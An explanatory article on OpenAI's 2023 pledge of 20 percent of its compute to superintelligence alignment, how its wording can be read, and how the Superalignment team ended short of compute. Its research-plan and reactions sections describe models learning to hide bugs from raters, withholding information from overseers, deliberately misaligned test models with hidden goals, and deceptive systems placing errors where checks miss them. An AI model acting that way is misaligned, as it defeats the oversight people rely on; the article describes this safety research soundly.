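# OpenAI's 20 Percent Compute Pledge for Superalignment and Its Collapse

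## What did OpenAI promise in July 2023?

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the safety problem of aligning superintelligence, over four years. Compute is the processing capacity used to train, study and run AI models. A new Superalignment team would lead the work. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that it had never received the promised compute.

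### OpenAI and its rivals in mid-2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit humanity. In 2019 it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return, while the non-profit's board kept control of the whole organisation. Microsoft, which supplied the data centres where OpenAI trained and ran its models, invested $1 billion that year and announced several billion more in January 2023. By then ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, had turned the research laboratory into a consumer business. GPT-4, the company's most capable model at the time of the pledge, followed in March 2023.

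OpenAI's main rivals were Google, Meta and Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded in 2021. Google had merged its two AI laboratories into Google DeepMind in April 2023. Elon Musk launched another rival, xAI, within days of OpenAI's announcement. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit whose director advised xAI, wrote in its newsletter that another top laboratory might increase the competitive pressure on all of them.

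All these companies wanted GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most AI compute. Nvidia designed most of the GPUs that AI companies bought, a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, made the most advanced ones, and after ChatGPT's release orders well exceeded supply. A GPU running a safety experiment could not at the same time train the next model or serve paying customers, so OpenAI was pledging compute that its product and research teams also needed.

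### Alignment, superintelligence and the need for compute

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system do what its developers intend. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system much more capable than any human. The Center for AI Safety compared the gap that might exist between such a system and humans to the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They added that nobody yet had a way to control it. They chose the term superintelligence over the more usual artificial general intelligence (a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks) to aim for the harder target.

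Their worry started with a method OpenAI already used, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the ones they prefer, and developers train the model to give more answers like those. RLHF had worked better than Leike expected. In an August 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he said that people preferred a small model trained with RLHF to GPT-3 without it, even though GPT-3 was about a hundred times larger.

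But RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a rater misses a bug in code that a model wrote, the training rewards the model for the buggy code. The rater's feedback then fits "don't write bugs that humans find" as well as it fits the rule the developers wanted, "don't write bugs". This flaw was tolerable with GPT-4 because people could still follow most of what the model produced. Leike did not expect it to stay tolerable as models took on work that no rater could check.

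Some alignment research needs little more than pen and paper, but Leike's programme needed GPUs because he was betting on methods that would improve with more compute. In one project, for example, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each neuron in an older model, GPT-2, responds to. Neurons are the small computing units that make up a model, and GPT-2 has about 300,000 of them. Most of the explanations were poor, Leike said, and doing the same for GPT-4's own neurons would have been very expensive and not yet worth the cost. If the method improved, though, the supply of chips would limit its use. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview from three weeks after the announcement, he explained the 20 percent by saying that the general strategy was to turn compute into alignment.

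### The announcement

The goal was "to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years", or by mid-2027. Sutskever and Leike called this incredibly ambitious and said success was not guaranteed. They added in a footnote that a solution would have to come with evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. Leike told 80,000 Hours that four years was a middle ground, since no one knew how much time there was and he wanted a deadline the team might meet.

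Sutskever and Leike were to lead the team together, and Sutskever made the subject his core research focus. Chief scientists do not usually take over safety teams, so his move was a sign of commitment apart from the compute. In July 2023, Leike said the team had about 20 people, would perhaps have 30 by the end of the year, and would probably never have more than a hundred. Most came from OpenAI's earlier alignment team. The half of that team that studied problems future models would raise became the Superalignment team. The other half had worked on models that OpenAI was about to release, and after ChatGPT's success that work had spread to other teams and involved, by Leike's estimate, more than a hundred people. OpenAI presented the new effort as an addition to its work on the safety of current products.

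OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". It gave no quantity in chips or dollars and no yearly schedule. One of Fortune's sources later said the Superalignment team never learned how the company would calculate the share. When asked on the AXRP podcast why the figure was 20 percent rather than 5 or 80, Leike said it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious. A much larger share would have raised the question of whether OpenAI could keep the promise and still train frontier models.

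In the next sentence of the announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to putting them into products. Leike similarly said in August that the compute was for the problem and not necessarily for his team, after an 80,000 Hours interviewer remarked that the new team must have an extraordinary amount of compute per person. He said his group might develop a method, and another team that was good at large-scale engineering might then use much of the compute to run it.

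The announcement was also a recruiting notice. It ended with an appeal to machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment.

### The research plan

OpenAI's team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system able to do alignment research at roughly human level, and have it do most of the remaining work of aligning a superintelligence. Leike said he did not know how to align one and doubted that anyone did. The automated researcher would first help people align the next, somewhat more capable model. That model would help with the one after it, and so on up to superintelligence.

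Other people, at OpenAI and elsewhere, were already making models more capable, and Leike assumed that a model clever enough to do research would come along whatever his team did. GPT-4 was not clever enough; the team had tried it on alignment research and found it of little use. Leike saw his team's job as making such a model trustworthy and finding out whether it was.

Scalable oversight was meant to solve the rater's problem by giving the rater an AI assistant. It relies on the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. For example, a person who would never find a bug unaided can often confirm one that an assistant points out. OpenAI had already tested a simple version in which people looked for flaws in written summaries. Leike reported that people given critiques from a GPT-3.5-generation model found about 50 percent more flaws than people without them. He also wanted to test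 whether an assistant was withholding information from the rater. Researchers would plant a flaw in a piece of work, train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the sound one, and ask another copy to write a critique. If the trained copy detected flaws that the critique left out, the model would be withholding information.

Even with assistants, people can check only a fraction of what a model does. Researchers who work on generalization study how a model behaves on the rest, especially whether training on easy tasks that people can grade carries over to hard tasks that they can't. The team first used the questions in a dataset that a small model answered correctly as a stand-in for easy tasks. It trained a large model on only those questions and tested it on the others.

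The team planned to validate the training, or check whether it had worked, with two kinds of automated search. One would look for situations in which the model misbehaves, and the other for signs of trouble inside the model, such as internal activity associated with deception. Leike insisted on keeping these checks out of the training. If developers train a model to pass a test, it will probably learn to pass it, and they can then infer little else from the result.

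In adversarial testing, the team would deliberately train a misaligned model and see whether the team's checks detected it. The model's hidden goal would be harmless, such as running a computer command that does nothing. Leike compared the exercise to hiring someone to break into an office and shake your hand.

Leike also gave AXRP a rough timetable. After two years, the team should know which techniques it would use and have mostly engineering left to do. After three, the automated alignment researcher should be nearly finished, provided that capable enough models existed. The fourth year was for aligning superintelligence itself. If AI progressed more slowly than expected, the project would take longer, but Leike did not mind because the problem would then be less urgent.

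Under this plan, people would do a shrinking share of the work. Leike hoped to hand over 99 or even 99.9 percent of the tasks to AI, starting with running experiments and moving on to choosing which ones to run. Humans would read the system's results, publish them for outside criticism and decide whether to act on them. They would also try to keep a general understanding of what the system was doing once they could no longer follow the details. Leike wanted independent auditors too, because a team inside OpenAI had a strong incentive to convince itself that its own models were safe.

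### First reactions

In posts that appear in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" and was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research until then. No one outside OpenAI could check that comparison, because the company had not published the amount. The Center for AI Safety agreed that no leading laboratory or government had made a larger single commitment to AI safety research, but noted that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had suggested a share of about 50 percent.

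Much of the coverage described the pledge less precisely than the announcement did, and could easily make it seem bigger than it was. The Center for AI Safety wrote of "20% of OpenAI's compute", and the 80,000 Hours host introduced his interview by mentioning over 20 percent of the company's computational resources. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which can be read as including chips it had not yet bought.

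Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter on AI, pointed out that a fifth of the compute secured so far would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI grew. He was still impressed, because it was far more than anyone had expected, and he called it a real and meaningful commitment. He also liked the team's readiness to change its approach.

He was deeply sceptical of the approach itself. A system that can do alignment research at human level can also do research on making AI more capable, so the plan's first step seemed to him to be building the kind of system the plan was supposed to make safe. He also expected small errors to pass from each generation of models to the next. Checking work may usually be easier than doing it, but he did not accept that this holds in the cases that matter, because a deceptive system would put its errors where they are hard to check. Leike's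 evidence does not settle this, because people could recognise the flaws in his experiments once someone had pointed them out.

Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, objected more bluntly that developers have to solve alignment before they build a human-level system, or they will not control it. Leike replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that getting a roughly human-level system aligned enough to help is much easier than solving the whole problem. Leahy granted the point and asked how OpenAI would make sure the system was no more than human-level.

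Others doubted OpenAI more than they doubted the plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, offered to bet that the team would end up working on whatever was commercially useful. Leike answered that some of the work, such as scalable oversight, would be commercially useful, but that most of it probably would not. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about alignment, asked how the team would notice that it was failing. Leike told him that the team would watch the data, including how well the alignment of GPT-5 went.

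He described to AXRP a failure that worried him more than an openly misaligned model, which he thought nobody would release. In his example, a company has a new model that is probably safe and would bring in a billion dollars a week if released. The alignment experts are uneasy and ask for a week's delay, then another, but their tests remain inconclusive while the commercial pressure mounts. His remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment, so that the experts would have more than unease to justify a delay.

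In June 2026, nearly three years after the pledge, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, gave an interview that Tom Reed summarised for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Irving said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that he had seen no compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI surpassed human level.

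## How much compute did the wording commit OpenAI to?

OpenAI's announcement left open which compute the 20 percent was a share of, when in the four years the company would supply it, and who would use it. Depending on the answers, OpenAI owed anywhere from a fifth of all the compute it would have until July 2027 down to about half a percent of it, or less.

### Twenty percent of what?

OpenAI stated the pledge twice in the announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", but further down it wrote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which is ambiguous. If "over the next four years" goes with "dedicating", OpenAI was promising a fixed amount and giving itself four years to supply it. If the phrase goes with "secured", the base seems to include compute that OpenAI had yet to acquire.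 Press accounts differed. The South China Morning Post seemed to include future chips, while The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment* gave the amount as 20 percent of "today's secured computing power".

The words "to date" strongly support the fixed-amount reading, because they exclude compute OpenAI had not yet secured. Leike's remarks support it too. In his thread on the announcement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), he wrote that OpenAI was committing "20% of its compute to date". Three weeks later Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked him whether OpenAI would keep to roughly that proportion as new compute came in. Leike said it depended on how things went, though he could simply have said yes if the pledge had covered future compute. He added that the team might need much less than the 20 percent, or a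 lot more, in which case it would have to go back and ask.

Leike also defined the base, compute secured to date, as everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus everything it had ordered, and he gave 80,000 Hours the same definition in August. Jeremy Kahn's report for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), describes the base as "then-available computing resources", which is a little narrower because it leaves out the orders.

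Those orders are the best argument for a much larger base, because securing compute "requires commitments made years in advance", as Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). If OpenAI had already contracted in July 2023 for most of the chips it expected to use until 2027, a fifth of its secured compute would have been close to a fifth of all the compute it expected to use in that period. But it is hard to see how OpenAI could have signed for that much when it was about a tenth of the size it reached in 2025. By Friar's figures, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and its capacity grew almost tenfold.

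### The sums

Even with the base settled, the promise could have meant different amounts of compute. One of Kahn's anonymous sources listed possible schedules: 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or "1% or 2% for the first three years", with most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

An example shows how much these differ. Let K be the compute that OpenAI's July 2023 capacity could supply in one year, measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Suppose for now that all of this capacity was already running and that capacity triples each year. OpenAI then has K in the first year, 3K in the second, 9K in the third and 27K in the fourth, for a total of 40K.

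A fifth of all OpenAI's compute over the four years is 8K. A fifth of K each year totals 0.8K. That yearly 0.2K is 20 percent of OpenAI's compute in the first year, but 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. Five percent of K each year totals 0.2K, and its share falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. The most generous reading therefore provides forty times as much compute as 5 percent of K a year, although people could describe either as "20 percent".

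The two smaller amounts differ because "compute" can mean machines or the work that machines do. A fifth of the machines for four years is 0.2K a year, or 0.8K in total. If the compute secured means one year's work, a fifth of it spread over four years is 0.05K a year, or 0.2K in total.

How OpenAI gets its chips supports the larger of these amounts. It rents nearly all of them from cloud companies. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a methods paper by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, reports that OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts. The chips therefore stay in use at OpenAI for several years. A company that has rented a chip for four years has secured four years of its work, and there is no obvious reason to count only the first. If the contracts were shorter than four years, the total would be below 0.8K.

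### OpenAI's actual growth

The assumption that capacity triples each year holds for electrical power, according to Friar's figures. She said the data centres OpenAI uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Power therefore tripled in 2024 and grew 3.2-fold in 2025.

The power figures probably understate the growth in compute, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a leading GPU of 2023) with the same theoretical computing power. OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly a fourfold increase each year.

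If capacity quadruples each year, the four years supply K, 4K, 16K and 64K, or 85K in total. A fifth of the total rises to 17K. The fixed amounts don't change, so the most generous reading provides 85 times as much compute as 5 percent of K a year.

| Reading of the pledge | Total over four years | Share of each year's compute if capacity triples (%) | Share of each year's compute if capacity quadruples (%) |
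|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, including later growth | 8K (tripling) or 17K (quadrupling) | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| 20% of K each year | 0.8K | 20, 6.7, 2.2, 0.7 | 20, 5, 1.3, 0.3 |
| 5% of K each year | 0.2K | 5, 1.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 5, 1.3, 0.3, 0.1 |
| 1% of K for three years, then 17% | 0.2K | 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 |

The fourfold figure is an estimate. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales each year to infer which chips OpenAI was renting, and its later documentation gives a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, gives nearly the same result for the end of 2025 but a higher one for the end of 2024. That makes growth during 2025 about 3.2-fold instead of 4.5-fold. Because of rounding, a published 0.2 gigawatts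 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, so power may have grown between 2.2-fold and 4.3-fold in 2024.

The published figures also don't cover the end of the pledge period. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and estimates that 12 gigawatts by the end of that year would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. A slowdown of that size changes the example only modestly. If capacity triples twice and then grows 2.5-fold, the four-year supply is 35.5K instead of 40K, and a fifth of that total is 7.1K instead of 8K.

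If the 100,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2023 were roughly what it had running or on order in July, a fifth would have been 20,000. Those 20,000 would have made up 5 percent of OpenAI's chips by the end of 2024 and about 1.2 percent by the end of 2025, when a fifth of the total would have been some 340,000.

### Chips on order

In the example so far, all the secured capacity was already running in July 2023. Leike's definition also includes chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the base larger than K. If OpenAI had orders for twice as much capacity as it was running, the base would be 3K. A fifth of that each year would be 0.6K, and the four-year total would be up to 2.4K, or 6 percent of the 40K supply instead of 2 percent. The total would be somewhat lower because chips that arrived in 2024 could not run for four full years by July 2027. The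 most generous reading does not change, since it already includes every chip OpenAI would receive in the period.

Large orders would also have made it impossible to supply the compute evenly from the start. In July 2023, supplying 0.6K a year would have taken 60 percent of the chips running. Leike had doubted that OpenAI could spare much more than 20 percent, so probably no one intended that, and some of the compute would have had to wait for deliveries. The more undelivered compute OpenAI counted as secured, the larger its total pledge was, and the better its excuse for supplying little in the first year.

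It is unclear what counts as an order when a company rents its compute. Friar wrote that OpenAI relied on a single provider in early 2023, and Leike did not say whether an expansion that the two companies had planned but not signed would count. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that OpenAI's published figures probably leave out. Epoch AI estimates that these chips amount to up to about a quarter of the capacity OpenAI rents for itself. OpenAI may be unable to move them to research, so "secured" does not describe them well, but including them would raise the base again.

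### Why the deadline matters

Four years from the announcement is July 2027. The announcement sets no amount for any earlier date, so the back-loaded schedule that Kahn's source mentioned is almost impossible to fault before then.

Suppose OpenAI had to supply 0.2K in total and supplied 1 percent of K in each of the first three years, leaving 17 percent for the last. If its capacity tripled annually, that 17 percent of K would be only 0.6 percent of the fourth year's compute. If it had to supply 0.8K and supplied nothing for three years, it would need 3 percent of the fourth year's compute. Using every chip it had, OpenAI could supply 0.8K in under 11 days and 0.2K in under three. An auditor who found in early June 2027 that OpenAI had spent no compute on superintelligence alignment could therefore say that the company was very unlikely to keep its promise, but not that it had broken it.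 Even if the promise covered a fifth of all OpenAI's compute over the four years, the company could supply nothing for three years and then meet it with about 30 percent of the fourth year's compute.

It was reasonable to leave much of the compute until late. Leike told 80,000 Hours that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and that the team would need the most compute once it had an automated alignment researcher to run. On his timetable, that was the third year at the earliest. He told AXRP that the team first had to work out how to use the compute well. This would explain low use by a team with little need for GPUs, but it fits less well with what Kahn's sources said, which was that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs.

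Leike's remarks also suggest that OpenAI was promising compute on request, up to a limit. He told AXRP that the commitment assured the team there would be compute if its strategy worked, and he acknowledged that it might not need the full amount. On this reading, the team could ask for little and leave most of the 20 percent unused without any breach. But if the team was far below the limit and had a good use for more compute, OpenAI would break the promise as soon as it refused, whether in 2023 or 2027. The announcement itself contains no condition about need, and "dedicating" could equally describe compute set aside in advance or compute available on request.

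### Who was to use it?

Read on its own, the announcement's opening paragraph suggests that the pledged compute was for the Superalignment team to use. In one sentence, OpenAI said it was "starting a new team" and dedicating the compute "to this effort".

The fuller statement refers to "many teams", which supports the broader reading, as does Leike's remark to 80,000 Hours that the compute was for the problem. He had already corrected himself on this point when speaking to AXRP, changing "this effort" to "the effort of aligning superintelligence". Only the announcement's opening paragraph therefore supports the narrower reading, though it was the most prominent part of the announcement and the 80,000 Hours host read it out to his listeners.

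The team's work was to be in addition to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias, disinformation and the safety of current models, so compute for that existing work was not compute for aligning superintelligence. In 2024, OpenAI described the pledge as one to AI safety across the company, a broader category than either sentence of the announcement had used.

It is hard to separate work on superintelligence alignment from work on products. If engineers used a new oversight method to train GPT-5, the same chip-hours would both train a product and test a technique meant for superintelligence. OpenAI gave no rule for counting such chip-hours toward the 20 percent.

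This uncertainty makes the one about the amount harder to resolve. Suppose OpenAI supplied 0.8K over the four years and an engineering team used three quarters of it to run Superalignment's methods at scale. The Superalignment team would have 0.2K, the same as if OpenAI had promised 5 percent a year and given the team all of it. Someone who knew only the team's own usage could not tell these cases apart.

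### The best-supported reading

The wording and Leike's explanations best support reading the pledge as a fixed amount of compute, equal to a fifth of the capacity OpenAI had running or on order in July 2023. OpenAI was to supply it by July 2027 to whichever of its teams were working on superintelligence alignment.

The pledge more plausibly meant a fifth of that capacity in each of four years than a twentieth, though the text does not settle it. The long rental contracts support this reading, and so does Leike's worry that a much larger share would have made people doubt the promise, since even 10 percent a year, twice the lower figure, would have raised no such doubt. Twenty percent would have been a real sacrifice in the first year, though growth would soon have made it a small one.

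On this reading, the pledge came to 0.8K, excluding any chips on order. That is 2 percent of OpenAI's compute over the four years if capacity triples annually, and a little under 1 percent if it quadruples.

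## What happened to the team and its compute?

The Superalignment team lasted a little over ten months. People who worked on it or with it say it never had anything close to the compute OpenAI had announced, and four put its share at 1 to 2 percent of the company's total. Nearly all of these people spoke anonymously. The main exception is Jan Leike, who publicly criticised OpenAI when he left.

### Quarterly budgets and flex requests

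Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked about endowing a prize, but in the spring of 2023 he began to argue for a team inside the company instead, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 profile of him in The New Yorker, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* (2026) quotes at length. They wrote that the promised compute was potentially worth more than a billion dollars, and Leike told them "it was a pretty effective retention tool". Mowshowitz concluded that the effort had always been fake. Leike's remark does not show that, since a promise can keep researchers at a company whether or not its leaders mean to honour it.

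The half-dozen anonymous sources who spoke to Kahn said the team got its GPUs from OpenAI's regular compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. The four-year pledge therefore depended on each reassessment, when the next model and paying customers also needed chips.

Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for flex compute, which is GPU capacity beyond their budgeted amount. A group that thought of a new experiment halfway through a quarter would need flex compute to start it before the next budget. Kahn's sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn.

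All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so OpenAI was refusing requests from a team already far below its announced share. The refusals alone would prove little, because chips were scarce and Kahn did not report how often other teams' requests failed. Members of the team would have known their own budget and the refusals firsthand. They were less likely to know the company's total compute, but the gap was so wide that a rough idea of the total was enough to tell that they were far short of 20 percent.

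TechCrunch, a technology news site, also reported in May 2024 that the team never received the 20 percent and could not do its job properly without it, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe*. TechCrunch and Kahn may have talked to some of the same people, so the second report may not add a new source.

### The dismissal and return of Altman

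On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed Altman. Sutskever, a board member, voted for the dismissal, and the board chose him to tell Altman.

In May 2026 he testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI by its co-founder Elon Musk that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, a Reuters report in Business Standard, adds that he put the evidence into a document for the board, which he said was 52 pages long. He also said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman.

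Helen Toner, another board member at the time, testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's firing. Fortune (2026) reported that she cited concerns about his honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever brought up safety indirectly, testifying that a company cannot reach any grand goal, including building safe AI, if its executives lack correct information. Both gave reasons that concerned Altman's conduct as a manager, not the Superalignment team's compute.

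Altman's dismissal became untenable over the weekend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned, Microsoft moved to hire Altman, and hundreds of employees threatened to quit, according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026). The remaining board members met with Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was "not excited" by the idea.

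By Monday Sutskever had changed sides. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he deeply regretted his role and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned. He signed the employees' petition for Altman's return, which he described in court as a "Hail Mary" to save the company from destruction. According to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, he still defended his reasons for wanting Altman gone but faulted the board for rushing, being inexperienced and relying on poor legal advice.

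Murati, who was briefly chief executive during the crisis, also wanted Altman back. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her recorded testimony that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. She nevertheless pressed the board to justify the dismissal more fully, because she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Murati took part in refusing the team's requests, but she had serious complaints of her own about Altman, so it would be too simple to treat her decisions as his.

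Altman was back as chief executive within days, and Sutskever lost his seat on the board.

Sutskever and Murati gave these accounts under oath, but more than two years after the events, by which time both had founded their own AI companies. Sutskever also held OpenAI shares worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason not to damage the company. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its non-profit mission, so the verdict does not establish whose account of November 2023 is right.

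Sutskever stayed on OpenAI's staff until May 2024, but Kahn's sources said he never returned to work. Some press reports said he was leading the Superalignment team remotely, but the sources said that after late November he had no access to the team's work and no part in directing it. In 2026, a lawyer for OpenAI said in court that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the crisis, which fits the sources' account.

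That left Leike to run the team alone. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had been the only person on it with enough political capital inside OpenAI to argue successfully for its compute. Kahn did not report any claim that executives cut the team's compute to punish Sutskever. Losing him could have been enough to hurt the team, which had to request its compute every quarter.

### When did the shortage begin?

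Five of Kahn's sources said the team's trouble getting compute worsened after the November crisis. Another disputed this, saying the trouble had been there from the start.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because the team could have been short of compute from July and shorter still from December. They differ on how serious the shortage was in the first four and a half months. Leike's statements fit the account of the five better. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" over the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also didn't complain about compute in his interviews in the summer of 2023, but he gave those within weeks of the announcement, before the team had been through many budget meetings.

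The team's needs may also have grown. In August 2023, Leike said none of its methods was ready to run at scale. By December the team had published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, and one of Kahn's sources said it had more ambitious ideas that it lacked the compute to pursue. If so, a budget that was enough in August could have been far too small by the new year without being cut.

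If the shortage began only in November, Sutskever's loss of power could explain most of it, but if the team was short of compute from July, OpenAI was already withholding compute while he was chief scientist, sat on the board and led the team. The five-to-one split among Kahn's sources does not settle the date, because Kahn did not say when each source began working with the team or how much of its budget they could see.

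### One to two percent

Farrow and Marantz, as relayed by Mowshowitz, give the most precise figure. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips".

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, so the team's 1 to 2 percent share was about 1,000 to 2,000. The pledged fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July was perhaps 20,000, so the team had between a twentieth and a tenth of the pledged amount. Even 5 percent of the July total would have been about 5,000.

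Growth in early 2024 doesn't close the gap. If OpenAI's capacity rose steadily towards Epoch AI's year-end estimate of 400,000, it had about 170,000 by mid-May. One to two percent of that was 1,700 to 3,400.

The team's share could have been even smaller if its chips were older than the rest of OpenAI's. Nvidia's A100, its leading GPU before the H100, has about a third of the H100's theoretical computing power. If the team had 2 percent of OpenAI's chips, all of them A100s, and the other 98 percent were H100s, it would have had about two-thirds of a percent of the company's computing power. OpenAI's stock of chips was more mixed than that, so any correction would be smaller, and none is needed if the four people were already counting computing power.

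It is also unclear whether the four meant 1 to 2 percent of all OpenAI's compute or only of its research compute. OpenAI used much of its compute to serve customers, and its researchers could not have had those chips in any case. The team's share of research compute was therefore higher than 1 to 2 percent if the four meant all compute, while its share of all compute was lower than that if they meant research compute.

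None of this changes the rough size of the shortfall, and four people who agree on a range are better evidence than one. But some or all of the four may also have been Kahn's sources, so the two investigations draw on somewhere between about six and ten people in total. Mowshowitz quotes no internal document that would confirm the figure.

Researchers on the team believed OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI denies this, but in the passage Mowshowitz quotes, the denial covers only that claim, not the 1 to 2 percent figure or the age of the team's cluster.

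Farrow and Marantz also reported that Leike complained to Murati about the compute, and that she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. This is the most damaging remark about the pledge attributed to an OpenAI executive, but it needs some care because it comes from Mowshowitz's quotation of a magazine's paraphrase, with no named source for the exchange and no reply from Murati.

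If she did say it, we still don't know whether she meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute every year or the smaller fixed amount that the wording better supports. Kahn's sources disagree about when the shortage began, and her remark gives some support to the one who said it was there from the beginning. An executive who thought the pledge had been unrealistic all along probably did not start to think so in November.

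### The departures of spring 2024

Leike's relations with the leadership were poor by February 2024. That month the Wall Street Journal described Altman's plan to raise $5 trillion to $7 trillion for a new chip venture, and many OpenAI employees first learned of it from the newspaper. Altman insisted at an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". According to Farrow and Marantz, as quoted by Mowshowitz, Leike then sent Altman a message urging him not to falsely suggest that the effort had approval.

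People had begun to leave by April. OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, for leaking information (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI but was not on the team, resigned that month and told the news site Vox that he had gradually lost trust in the company's leaders. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers besides Sutskever and Leike, from different teams, who left in the months before his article.

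On Monday 13 May, OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a new model that could hold a spoken conversation. The next day it announced that Sutskever was leaving (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). Within hours, Leike posted "I resigned". His last day at the company was Thursday 16 May (CNN, 2024). He explained his resignation on Friday, which Kahn mistakenly gives as the date he resigned.

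The two leaders left in very different ways. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, and he went on to found a company called Safe Superintelligence. When lawyers in the Musk case questioned him in October 2025, he said he had left because he had "a big new vision", according to Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*. He did not blame the shortage of compute, though he testified in 2026 that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term".

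Leike gave a shortage of compute as one of his reasons for leaving. In a series of posts on 17 May, he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. He wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that it had become harder to get the research done. He also wrote that safety had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products".

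In the last phrase, Leike was describing a period of years rather than GPT-4o specifically, which OpenAI had presented four days earlier. He also had concerns beyond compute. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running log of the resignations, reproduces a post in which he said OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including work on security, monitoring, adversarial robustness, alignment and the effects of AI on society. He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture.

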